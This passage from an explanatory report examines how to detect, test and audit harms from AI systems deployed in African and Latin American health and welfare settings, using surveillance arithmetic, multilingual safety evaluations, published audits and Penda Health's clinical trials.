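Every report considered so far has named the assistant. Often nobody will connect the harm to the assistant, and the only sign of a failure will be a rise in a harm that also has other causes, such as parents misreading a label.

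Let b be the number of such cases a month from other causes, and s the number the AI system adds. Over T months, the background cases produce b × r × T reports on average, with a standard deviation of about √(b × r × T). The AI system adds s × r × T reports. This increase stands out by z standard deviations once s × r × T reaches z × √(b × r × T), which takes about z²b / (s²r) months.

With z = 3, chance alone would produce such a rise about once in 740 checks. Suppose there are 1,000 background cases a month and the assistant adds 100. Reports no longer have to name the assistant, so the attribution filter no longer applies and r rises to 0.1 in Country A and 0.0012 in Country B. The rise then takes 9 months and 900 extra harmful events to stand out in Country A, and about 62 years and 75,000 events in Country B. In both countries, this takes longer than waiting for five reports that name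 the assistant, even though more reports come in.

Because s is squared, small failures are very hard to detect, and a failure that occurs a tenth as often harms ten times as many people before it shows up in the statistics. If the assistant added only 10 cases a month, Country A would need 75 years to detect the failure, and 9,000 people would have been harmed by then.

Tubert, Bégaud and colleagues (1992), in *Power and weakness of spontaneous reporting*, used a probability model to study a similar question about drugs: how the chance of discovering a new reaction depends on the reporting rate and the strength of the link between drug and reaction, among other things. More recent simulations confirm how much the background rate matters. *Generalised weibull model-based approaches to detect non-constant hazard* evaluated statistical tests for detecting drug reactions in data that follow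 patients over time. When the data contained 50 reactions or fewer, one test caught 78% of early reactions at a background rate of 1% and 37% at a rate of 5%. With 120 reactions or more, the tests could reach full accuracy whatever the background rate.

The formula is unreliable when background cases are rare, because it relies on the bell curve, which is a fair approximation only when roughly ten or more background reports are expected. With one background case a month, the formula implies that Country A would detect the assistant's 100 cases within seven hours, before even one report was likely to have arrived. For rare harms, k / r is the better guide. A cautious deployer can calculate both and plan for the longer wait.

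It also assumes that someone knows b. If a health ministry knows the usual number of cases only to within 10%, it can't recognise a 10% increase however long it waits. Comparing clinics that use the assistant with similar clinics that don't would avoid part of the problem.

Changes in reporting can also look like changes in harm. Drug regulators often compare the share of one drug's reports that concern a given reaction with the same share for other drugs. *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems* (van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues, 2002) shows that only some kinds of under-reporting bias this comparison. If doctors report a tenth of everything, the shares stay the same. But if doctors read in the newspaper about a chatbot and liver damage and start reporting that combination more than any other, the comparison is biased.

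Corrections for under-reporting may be too small. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests checking whether chance could explain the observed cases, then repeating the check with the number of cases multiplied by up to ten. The right multiplier would be about 17 at medicine's median reporting rate, and over 8,000 for reports that name the assistant in Country B.

### Looking for failures instead of waiting

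With active monitoring, the deployer reviews a random sample of conversations and no longer depends on r. If a share p of conversations contains a harmful answer, the chance that a sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn). That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, reviewers have to read about 30,000 of them, which takes 500 hours at a minute each.

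The same arithmetic applies to waiting. For a 95% chance of at least one report, about 3/r harmful events have to occur.

| Method | Harmful events by then | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for one report, Country A | 60 | 18 days |
| Waiting for one report, Country B | 25,000 | 21 years |
| Ten people reading 30,000 conversations from the first day, either country | about 30 | about 9 days |

Reviewing conversations modestly improves detection in Country A, but in Country B it is the only method with a realistic chance of finding the failure while the model is still in use.

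By the same rule, if reviewers read n conversations and find no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the same limit for drug reactions and also applies it to subgroups of patients. For an AI system, the subgroups that matter most are usually languages. Suppose a failure occurs in only one language, which accounts for 2% of conversations, and affects one in 10,000 conversations in that language. A random sample of 30,000 conversations would include about 600 in that language, giving reviewers a 6% chance of seeing the failure. To rule out a failure that common in each of five languages, the deployer needs 30,000 conversations from each, or 150,000 in total. If a language has 3,000 conversations a month, collecting 30,000 takes ten months.

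It is also hard to tell how common a failure is from seeing it once. *Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation*, the plan for a study of a herbal medicine, calculates that 3,800 patients would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a reaction that affects 0.079% of patients. The researchers chose to enrol 20,000, partly to estimate the rate more precisely.

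All this assumes that reviewers recognise harmful answers. If they catch only half, they have to read twice as many conversations. Software can screen far more text than people, but a screening model that is weak in a regional language may overlook the errors the assistant makes in that language. Reviewers also see only the conversation. They can spot a double dose of paracetamol, but they can't tell whether the parent gave it, and a harmful credit decision may look normal on the page. For such cases the deployer has to phone a sample of users or send test customers.

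Recruiting people to report is a cheaper step in the same direction. The FDA set up MedSun, a network mainly of hospitals, to overcome under-reporting of device problems. According to GAO, the FDA received 0.045 reports per hospital before MedSun and about 7.5 per hospital a year within the network. If the first figure is also annual, that is about 170 times as many. Facilities that join such a network are probably keener to report than average, so a ministry couldn't expect the same increase everywhere. But the comparison suggests that reporting depends heavily on somebody asking for it. The legal duty to report had much less effect. GAO found that hospitals and other facilities failed to report about 5,000 device-related deaths between fiscal years 1992 and 1995, which the FDA knew about only because manufacturers reported them.

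### Who can review the conversations

When a developer hosts the model, every conversation passes through its servers, wherever the user lives. The developer can sample 30,000 conversations in a given language without help from a local regulator, hospital or newspaper. The regulator in Country B may have no legal right to those records and no staff to read them.

Failures can far outnumber the cases that are publicly reported, as estimates of chatbots' replies about suicide suggest. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimated that there were 4 million bad replies in 2025, while its search of the AI Incident Database for that year found six individual cases. The estimate rests on figures that OpenAI published in October 2025, including that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate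 and the case count measure different things, since most bad replies don't lead to an injury that a journalist could report. The estimate may also be too high, because it applies results from a set of deliberately difficult conversations to all conversations on the subject. But even if it is ten times too high, public reports would give almost no idea of the scale.

Reviewing conversations for safety puts users' privacy at risk. People tell a clinic assistant about pregnancies, infections and violence at home, and a reviewer who speaks a language with few speakers may come from the same town as the person whose conversation they are reading. A government can also demand the records kept for these reviews, and a thief can steal them. Removing names, showing reviewers only the relevant passage and deleting the sample afterwards reduce the risk, though a rare illness in a small village can identify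 someone without a name. Users should know about the reviews beforehand, though some will then tell the assistant less.

A deployer's contract may also forbid the developer from keeping conversations. That protects patients, but someone still has to review them, and the contract needs to specify who.

None of this works for the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. DeepSeek can see what people type into its own app but not into a clinic network's copy of its model. The clinic network can see this if it keeps the logs and has people to read them, and the records then need not leave the country. If the model runs offline on a parent's phone, there may be no log to sample, and the clinic will have to call parents and ask what dose they gave.

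## Testing and auditing a system on the people it will serve

A clinic network that finds wrong doses by phoning parents finds them only after babies have received them. Testing before launch can catch the more common failures earlier, provided the testers use the languages, illnesses and products of the people who will rely on the system. Rare failures will still get through. If 3,000 test questions produce no failures, the 3/n rule rules out only failure rates above about one in 1,000, so the deployer still has to sample conversations after launch.

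### What changes from one country to another

An answer that is correct in one country can be dangerous in another. Children's paracetamol syrup comes in several strengths, some about twice as concentrated as others. If a chatbot gives the dose in millilitres for the syrup common in America, a parent with a stronger local syrup may give double the intended dose. A tester who checks the answer against an American textbook will mark it correct.

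Disease rates change what a result means, even when the software works equally well everywhere. Suppose a hypothetical tool that listens to coughs flags 90% of people who have tuberculosis and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. In a clinic where 30% of coughing patients have the disease, 79 of every 100 people it flags are ill. In a clinic where only 2% have it, about 16 of every 100 are. However, the tool misses more ill people in the clinic with more disease, at 30 per 1,000 patients compared with 2 in the other.

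Laws also differ between countries. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that used a question about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* to check whether a model would help someone infringe copyright. Canadian reviewers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the model had no reason to refuse. Prices matter too. Advice to buy a treatment that costs a month's wages is no use to most parents, and a credit model trained before a currency lost half its value will assess every income wrongly.

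### Accuracy in local languages

Clinics with poor internet connections often need models small enough to run on their own computers, and these can fail in languages that the leading models handle well. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models and one leading model, a version of Google's Gemini, on twelve questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. The questions came in matching English and Hausa versions. Tens of millions of people speak Hausa in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. One question was whether a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months can stop treatment, which lasts six months. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigeria's national treatment guidelines, from 2 for correct to −1 for harmful.

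The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while Gemini fell only from 2.00 to 1.75. One small model answered many Hausa questions in Swahili, an unrelated language. The two small models with extra medical training did no better in Hausa than the other small models.

The study covers only 128 answers, and the two raters often disagreed about which ones were harmful. The share of the small models' Hausa answers counted as harmful fell from 38% to 25% when the researchers decided to count garbled answers as harmful only in emergencies. But both raters, working separately, found the same large gap between the small models and Gemini, so a clinic network that plans to run a small model can't rely on test results for the developer's best one.

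Extra training on local questions can also make a model worse. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026) compares a maternal health model and a vaccination model from HelpMum, a Nigerian health organisation, with the Llama model they were both built from. Two Nigerian doctors rated the answers to 100 questions in each field. The maternal health model had half as many critical problems as the original, but the vaccination model, which was trained on a quarter as many examples as the maternal one, had nearly three times as many. With only 100 questions in each field, a handful of answers could account for much of the difference. Still, a deployer who had tested only the maternal health model would have had no reason to suspect that the vaccination model was worse than the original.

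When people speak to a system instead of typing, it can transcribe their words wrongly before the model tries to answer. *AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026) collects 61 hours of speech from YouTube videos and podcasts in 16 African languages and varieties. The speakers switch between languages, as many Africans do, often several times in a sentence. The researchers ran five speech recognition systems on 12 of the languages and counted the wrong, missing and added words.

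The best system made 36 errors per 100 words on average, and the other four made between 51 and 60. In Luganda, a major language of Uganda, the systems made between 44 and 96. One system that nominally supports more than 1,600 languages made 85 errors per 100 words in Luganda, so a list of supported languages is a poor guide to accuracy. The researchers told every system the main language in advance, which a real phone service often couldn't do, so errors may be more common in actual use. The researchers' employer, Intron Health, appears to make the best-scoring system, so the ranking needs an independent check.

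Accents can matter a lot in a clinic. Without them, the Yoruba word *igba* can mean "two hundred", "time", "calabash" or "garden egg".

### Safeguards in local languages

Developers train models to refuse requests for help with crime or violence, but this training works less well in some languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of a small Llama model on 75 harmful requests, each in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but gave 35 out of 375 (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because with only 75 requests the true English rate could be as high as 4%. The test also relied on software for translation and grading.

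Government AI institutes have run larger tests together. In early 2025 Singapore's institute led a group from Kenya, Japan, Canada and several other countries that tested two open-weight models in ten languages. The group translated more than 6,000 questions about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions, and people rated the answers. Vij and colleagues report that 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's were acceptable on average, and that every language came within about 10 to 15% of English. English did worse than other languages on privacy. In Kiswahili the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories, and some answers began with a warning but then gave part of the harmful information. Both models are now old, and the results come from a single run in each language.

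In July 2025 the institutes tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, for leaks of sensitive information and help with fraud. Kenya contributed some of the tasks. According to *International joint testing exercise*, a report by Britain's AI Security Institute, the agents behaved safely in about 40% of English tasks, slightly more often than in the other eight languages overall. In its best language, one model behaved safely in 57% of tasks and the other in 35%. The agents failed most tasks even in English, which a deployer who looked only at the small gap between English and the other languages would have missed.

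Testers often use another AI model to grade the answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. The institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, expects new outside evaluators to start with automated tests, as NAAIMES (2026) explains in its guide to good practice. But someone has to check the grader in each language and for each kind of task. In the ten-language test, the grader disagreed with people on 19% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, but on no more than about 5% in Kiswahili. In the test of agents, two graders disagreed with people on 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. This time Kiswahili was among the three languages where grading was least reliable, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

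*AfriGuard* (2026) found that models often failed to help with harmful requests in African languages only because their replies were garbled or incomplete. A test that counts every unhelpful reply as a refusal will make such a model look safe, but the next version may help with those requests if it writes the language better.

For the clinic chatbot, a reasonable test would start with questions that parents have asked local nurses, with the dialects, mixed languages and spelling mistakes left in. It would also cover the syrups that nearby shops sell. Two fluent speakers, working separately, would give each answer one mark for medical correctness, judged against national guidelines, and another for language. The network would repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model.

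### A child-welfare model in Latin America

A nurse can spot a wrong dose in a chatbot's answer, but a child's risk score is much harder to judge on its own, so an auditor has to compare many scores with what later happened. Eticas did this in 2019 and 2020 for the Latin American child-welfare model whose audit report was never released. Galdon Clavell and Magaard published the main findings in July 2026 without naming the country.

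The model scores each of 3.9 million children using 280 variables from seven government sources, including the census, school records and criminal records. Offices in pilot areas receive monthly alerts about the 5% of children with the highest scores.

The children's offices understood the score as the risk that someone would violate a child's rights. No database records such violations, so the developers tried five measurable proxies and chose the one the model could predict best, entry into a protection programme that separates the child from the family. But many children suffer serious abuse or neglect without entering such a programme, because it is full, a judge decides against it, or the agency never hears of them. The model therefore finds children who resemble the agency's past cases and may miss the kinds of children the agency has always failed to notice.

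The model's reported accuracy of 0.94 measures how well it ranks children. Given a random pair of children, one who was separated and one who wasn't, the model gives the separated child the higher score 94% of the time. At the threshold for sending alerts, however, it found only 73% of the children who were separated.

Separation is also rare, at about 3 children in every 1,000. The 0.94 is a measure that doesn't depend on how common separation is, so strictly speaking this rarity doesn't inflate it, although Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that it does. For the same reason, the 0.94 doesn't show how many alerts are correct, and working that out takes some arithmetic.

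| Of 100,000 children | Separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| No alert | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Only about 4 in every 100 alerts concern a child who is separated. If the model screened all 3.9 million children, offices would receive 195,000 alerts. About 8,500 of those would be correct, and the model would miss about 3,200 separated children.

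Most of the false alarms come from the decision to send alerts for 5% of children when only 0.3% are separated. Even a perfect model would be right in only 6 of every 100 alerts. The alerts are still informative, since a child with an alert is about 50 times as likely to be separated as a child without one. Of every 100 children the actual model flags, 96 are never separated, but some of them may still be in real danger. Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what officials do next. An offer of help does little harm to a family that doesn't need it, but an investigation could do a lot.

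None of these figures applies to children aged 16 and 17, or to children without information about their parents. The developers left both groups out when they trained and tested the model, yet the system scores them every month.

The model may also underestimate the risk to some children who are in the data. It rated children with national citizenship as high-risk 1.62 times as often as it did foreign children, although migrant children may well be in more danger. Many migrant children have no national identity number, so the records probably contain less about them. The developers had deliberately left out indigenous status, but indigenous children still received higher risk predictions than others. Children with a relative who had been through the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely to be rated high-risk. Predicted risk also rose as parents' education and local incomes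 fell, and Eticas concluded that the model in practice detected poverty.

These differences don't prove that the model is biased, because real risk may also differ between the groups. To find out, an auditor needs to know which children belong to which group. Eticas therefore recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only. It also recommended telling caseworkers the 73% instead of the 0.94. Eticas doesn't know whether the ministry followed any of its advice, and outsiders can't check its findings against the full report.

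### Robot Laura in Brazil

Eticas's audit of Robot Laura is public, so anyone can check its figures. Laura's developers trained it to predict death in hospital from a patient's vital signs over 24 hours. Eticas examined 2,874 records from a hospital in southern Brazil. Laura predicted that 31% of men and 26% of women would die, but only 17% of men and 12% of women did. This overprediction was apparently by design, so that Laura would miss few patients in danger.

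Eticas concluded that Laura underestimates the risk to women aged 18 to 39 and advised hospitals to warn their staff. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Robô Laura* (2021) tabulates the counts behind that conclusion.

| Patients aged 18–39 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 217 | 143 |
| Deaths | 12 | 20 |
| Deaths that Laura missed | 1 (8.3%) | 1 (5.0%) |
| Alerts | 28 | 28 |
| Alerts followed by death | 11 (39%) | 19 (68%) |
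| Survivors with a false alarm | 17 of 205 (8.3%) | 9 of 123 (7.3%) |

The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Laura missed one death out of 12 in one group and one out of 20 in the other, which is too few to show a difference. The lower share of correct alerts for young women means that Laura raised too many alarms about them rather than too few, so that gap is less serious than it looks. The share was lower mostly because fewer of the young women died. Among survivors, Laura raised false alarms about women and men at nearly the same rate.

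The figures for patients aged 40 to 59 add a little evidence, since Laura missed 4 of 52 deaths among women and 2 of 60 among men. Across both age groups, it missed 5 of 64 deaths among women and 3 of 80 among men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about one time in four. Also, if staff acted on Laura's alerts, some of the "false alarms" could be patients who survived because staff responded.

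Eticas may still be right about young women, and warning staff takes little effort, but a firm answer would require many more patients. At this hospital's death rate, a sample would need about 1,800 young women to include 100 deaths. An auditor should do this calculation for the smallest group that matters before agreeing on how many records to examine.

Audit findings can also age quickly. This audit, published in December 2021, examined version 1.0 of the software, which dates from 2017.

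### Commissioning an audit

A deployer who wants an audit has to settle who pays for it, what the auditors may see, and who may publish the results. Past cases have combined these terms in different ways.

| System | Who started the audit | What the auditors could see | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Laura, Brazil | A development bank | Patient records and interviews with developers and staff | The full report |
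| Child-welfare model, Latin America | The institution that had funded the model | Extensive data, under a confidentiality agreement | Findings without names, six years later |
| Job-matching system, Latin America | An undisclosed client | Full records for 2018–2020, on more than 25,000 job seekers | Little: the report was never released |
| Pregnancy prediction, Salta | A university laboratory | The published description of the method | The findings |
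| Samagra Vedika, Telangana | Amnesty International | Nothing inside the system | Amnesty's method and its human rights findings |

The outsiders could publish their findings but saw little of the system. Eticas had much more access, but twice its client decided whether to publish. The Robot Laura audit had access and was published because the bank chose to allow both.

A deployer can agree in the contract, before anyone knows the results, that the auditors have the right to publish by a fixed date, after removing personal data and giving the deployer time to fix any security hole. The deployer could add a reply but not change the text. Auditors who hope for more work from the same client have a reason to be gentle, so it is better for a separate funder to pay them the same amount whatever they find.

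Auditors need access to records of what happened to people afterwards, as well as to the system's outputs. Without records of which children were separated, Eticas could not have found the 73%. The developer may hold some of these records, so the deployer needs a right to them in the purchase contract. Auditors also need to be able to repeat the tests after an update. Adan and colleagues treat this as part of independence, because an evaluator who loses access when a project ends can't tell whether the next version is any better.

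### Money, skills and access

Audits like these are rare. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments over ten years, of which perhaps ten to fifteen meet their strictest definition. They found no fully published independent audit of a system in use in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By contrast, the British government counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the United Kingdom in 2024, including 84 specialists.

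They argue that the shortage is mainly one of funding, and that skills will follow once somebody has to pay for audits. Their best evidence comes from thirteen lighter assessments that Eticas carried out with the German development agency GIZ in Africa and Asia Pacific between 2022 and 2026. Small teams did the work on budgets the paper describes as modest, though it doesn't give the cost. The teams found something to fix in every system. A Ugandan tool that estimates coffee harvests from photographs needed more balanced data on men and women, and its developers had to remove farmers' identities before releasing any records. A service giving farmers advice in Kenya and India had no plan for responding to AI incidents. Most of the systems were at an early stage, when such changes take little work.

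Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million spent each year specifically on AI for development. To their knowledge, none of these funders makes independent evaluation a binding condition of funding. They have an interest in changing this, because Eticas sells audits and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of auditors. But similar conditions have worked elsewhere. When medical journals began requiring researchers to register clinical trials in 2005, registrations on the main American site tripled within two years.

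A lack of skills is a stronger objection than the authors allow. They attribute Eticas's low costs to its experience of several hundred audits and assessments, which a new team in Kampala would lack. Adan and colleagues describe a Barcelona-led study of AI for reading fetal ultrasound scans, which used scans from hospitals in five African countries. The work ran on a single consumer graphics card, so expensive hardware wasn't the obstacle, but no African institution designed the evaluation or did the analysis.

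Evaluators may also lack access to the system, as Amnesty found in Telangana. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and found none with documented access to a company's model before release, so the results came too late to affect the launch. They argue that evaluators mainly lack control, meaning the power to choose what to test, run the tests, publish the results and continue afterwards. They rated only two projects as highly independent: one by Sunbird AI in Uganda, which used about 20 hours of processing time paid for by a foundation, and a South African language project that used its university's computers and volunteers and had no outside funding. They rated teams that designed their own tests but depended on free credits from AI or cloud companies as only partly independent.

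This pattern rests on only twelve projects, and it partly follows from their definitions, since they count the ability to run tests as part of independence. Their evidence from the government tests is more striking. Kenya wrote tasks for the agent test, but there is no record of it running the models in any of the joint exercises. The same is true of Canada, so lack of money can't be the whole explanation. Either country may have chosen its role.

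Funders could still help with more than money, because they can require access and publication as conditions of funding. The teams in the thirteen assessments shared their code, data and models with Eticas, and GIZ's support made that easier. Evaluators also have more freedom with a grant they control than with credits a company can withdraw.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to adopt five conditions:

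- Independent evaluation runs from design through deployment, in proportion to the system's power over people, and its cost is part of the deployment budget.
- It measures what happens to people, with local communities and experts helping to judge the results.
- It becomes part of the checks that funders already make on applicants and of their usual impact evaluations.
- The contract guarantees publication before there are any findings to suppress.
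- Funders pay for open tests and data that work with any company's model.

The last condition matters more when a developer helps to fund the deployment. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership for health, education and economic programmes in poorer countries. Part of that sum is credits for Anthropic's models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard worry that these programmes will depend on one company's model and on that company's tests of it.

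A condition also needs enforcement. New York City requires employers to publish audits of their hiring algorithms, but fewer than 5% of covered employers had done so. Funders could withhold the final payment until the audit is public. They would have to introduce the requirement gradually or pay for training first, because otherwise most of the work would go to experienced firms in rich countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want the expertise to stay where the systems are used. A funder could require a local team to lead part of each audit and keep the tests afterwards.

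Donors' conditions won't cover consumer chatbots or systems that governments pay for themselves, as Brazil and India increasingly do. A ministry buying one of these systems can put the same terms in its purchase contract. A clinic network without such a funder can start with the free guide that came out of the thirteen assessments, which includes question sets and worked examples, and ask a nearby university to carry out the assessment.

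## Deciding whether to launch, limit or wait

A deployer with good test results still doesn't know whether patients will do better with the system than without it. Finding out means letting some patients use it, and somebody has to decide how many, for how long, and what result would end the attempt.

One current example is Horizon 1000, through which OpenAI and the Gates Foundation are committing $50 million in funding, technology and technical support to bring AI tools to 1,000 African primary care clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda (OpenAI, *Horizon 1000*, 2026). Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria will follow, and Rwanda's technology minister has promised decision support for the country's more than 60,000 community health workers, according to Medical Device Network's *Gates Foundation and OpenAI forge $50m AI health partnership in Africa*.

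In July 2026, a Rwandan newspaper story republished by allAfrica, *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026), still described the programme as a plan that starts with a pilot, and gave no figure for how many clinics it had reached. Neither partner appears to have published that figure by early December. The foundation has meanwhile committed at least $1 billion to AI over two years, about 40% of it for health care (allAfrica, *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI*, 2026). *Gates Foundation and MTN launch AI maternal health platform* (Gioino, 2026) describes another $25 million scheme, with the phone company MTN, which aims to reach 500,000 Nigerian women by 2030.

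### What delay costs

According to OpenAI, sub-Saharan Africa is short of about 5.6 million health workers. Rwanda has one health worker for every 1,000 people, a quarter of what the World Health Organization recommends (Adegoke, 2026, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*). Many patients who do reach a clinic get poor care. In low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system (research cited by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

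NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a case at a Nairobi clinic where Vyonne Njeri treats patients on her own. She saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. An AI tool that reviewed her notes flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a sound that suggested a heart defect, and a specialist confirmed it. Njeri says that without the tool she would have sent him home.

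Without the tool, nobody would have filed a report about that boy. Weak institutions miss the harm caused by waiting just as they miss the harm caused by a launch, so a lack of complaints about the present situation is not a reason to keep it.

Bill Gates argued for an early start in Rwanda in July 2026, saying that AI will otherwise go to the rich countries that can pay for it, although Africa has the most overloaded health workers, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026). Delay also doesn't keep patients away from AI, because many already ask consumer chatbots about their health. A ministry that postpones a clinic tool may leave them using a chatbot without a clinician involved.

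### What a wide launch can hide

Someone could accept all of this and still oppose a wide launch, because a small harm per patient adds up across many patients. Penda Health, where Njeri works, has 16 clinics and about 400,000 visits a year, or 25,000 per clinic. A thousand clinics that busy would have 25 million visits a year. If a tool made treatment fail for two more patients in every 1,000, it would cause 50,000 extra failures a year, which would lead to about six usable reports at the reporting rate of the invented Country B. Many rural clinics see far fewer patients than Penda's, but even a tenth as many extra failures would matter.

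An existing regulator won't necessarily help. Agweyu and colleagues report that Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that Penda's tool fell outside its scope.

A launch can also be hard to undo. Clinicians who rely on a tool for years may lose some of their own skill, so withdrawing it could leave patients worse off than before the launch. Adegoke notes that earlier technology projects in poor countries struggled once the initial funding ran out, and that AI has continuing costs. A ministry shouldn't count on AI to replace lost aid. Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, reports that the foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, said efficiencies from AI can't make up for the billions governments have cut from global health.

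### Penda Health's first study

Both sides can cite Penda, which has produced some of the best evidence on AI in African clinics. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Its tool, AI Consult, sends their notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o while they work. A green tick means the model found no problem, a yellow bell offers advice, and a red pop-up warns of a serious problem and stays until the clinician acknowledges it.

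*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda introduced the tool in steps. The first version, in February 2024, gave advice only on request. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice, but by the 3/n rule this shows only that the rate of unsafe advice was probably below 3%. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran in "shadow mode", recording its alerts without showing them.

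The study covered 39,849 visits, though the totals for the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

Those percentages correspond to about 5.5 fewer visits with a diagnostic error per 100 and 7 fewer with a treatment error. This implies that the raters found treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 50% with it. Errors were common in ordinary care, and the tool prevented only a small share of them.

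The effect also depended on how Penda managed its staff. In February, clinicians with the tool made 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors than those without it, differences that chance could explain. Many clinicians were leaving red alerts unresolved, and the tool had become slow because so many people were using it at once, a problem that testing hadn't revealed. Penda sped it up, coached clinicians and showed each one how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert, which had been 35–40% in both groups, fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool. A ministry that adopts the software without the coaching may see as little improvement as Penda did in February.

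The study's weakness is that the doctors rated notes, not patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. When two doctors rated the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error. When Penda phoned patients after eight days, 3.8% of those treated with the tool's help weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't respond. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

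### The randomised trial

A second study measured what happened to patients. From April to July 2025, Agweyu and colleagues randomly gave AI Consult to 52 of 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics. They enrolled 9,691 patients and phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Six Kenyan family doctors, who didn't know which group a patient was in, judged whether treatment had failed. Failures included return visits for the same symptoms, unplanned emergency care, missed diagnoses, wrong prescriptions and deaths.

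Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, this means roughly 23% fewer of them. The adjusted estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data were consistent with anything from 13 fewer to 1 more.

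The notes were better again. There was no clear change in prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs, or in care for high blood pressure or malnourished children. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents a patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost. The trial had 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and reviewers linked none of them to the tool.

The family doctors also examined 1,000 red alerts.

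| Verdict on the advice | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 484 of those, the clinician had followed some of the advice, but presumably too little.

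By the end of the earlier study, about 35% of visits still began with a red alert. At that rate, even 11 unsafe alerts in every 1,000 would mean around 1,500 a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. The review covered only red alerts, so it can't show how often a green tick appeared beside a serious mistake.

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with much stronger models. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer versions to do better. That is likely, but a new model can also fail in new ways. This trial came out a year after its last patient enrolled, so a deployer who waits for a trial of the current model will always be a model or two behind.

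The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research, and two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The researchers randomly assigned clinicians rather than patients, so some clinics ended up with very uneven groups. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If Zimmerman's patients were sicker than Pipeline's, the tool would look worse than it was in the raw totals, even if it helped at both clinics.

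An invented example with two clinics shows how this happens.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 failures in 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 in 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 in 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 in 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both together | 98 in 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 in 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool has better results within each clinic but worse results overall, because most of the patients who got it were at the clinic where treatment fails more often.

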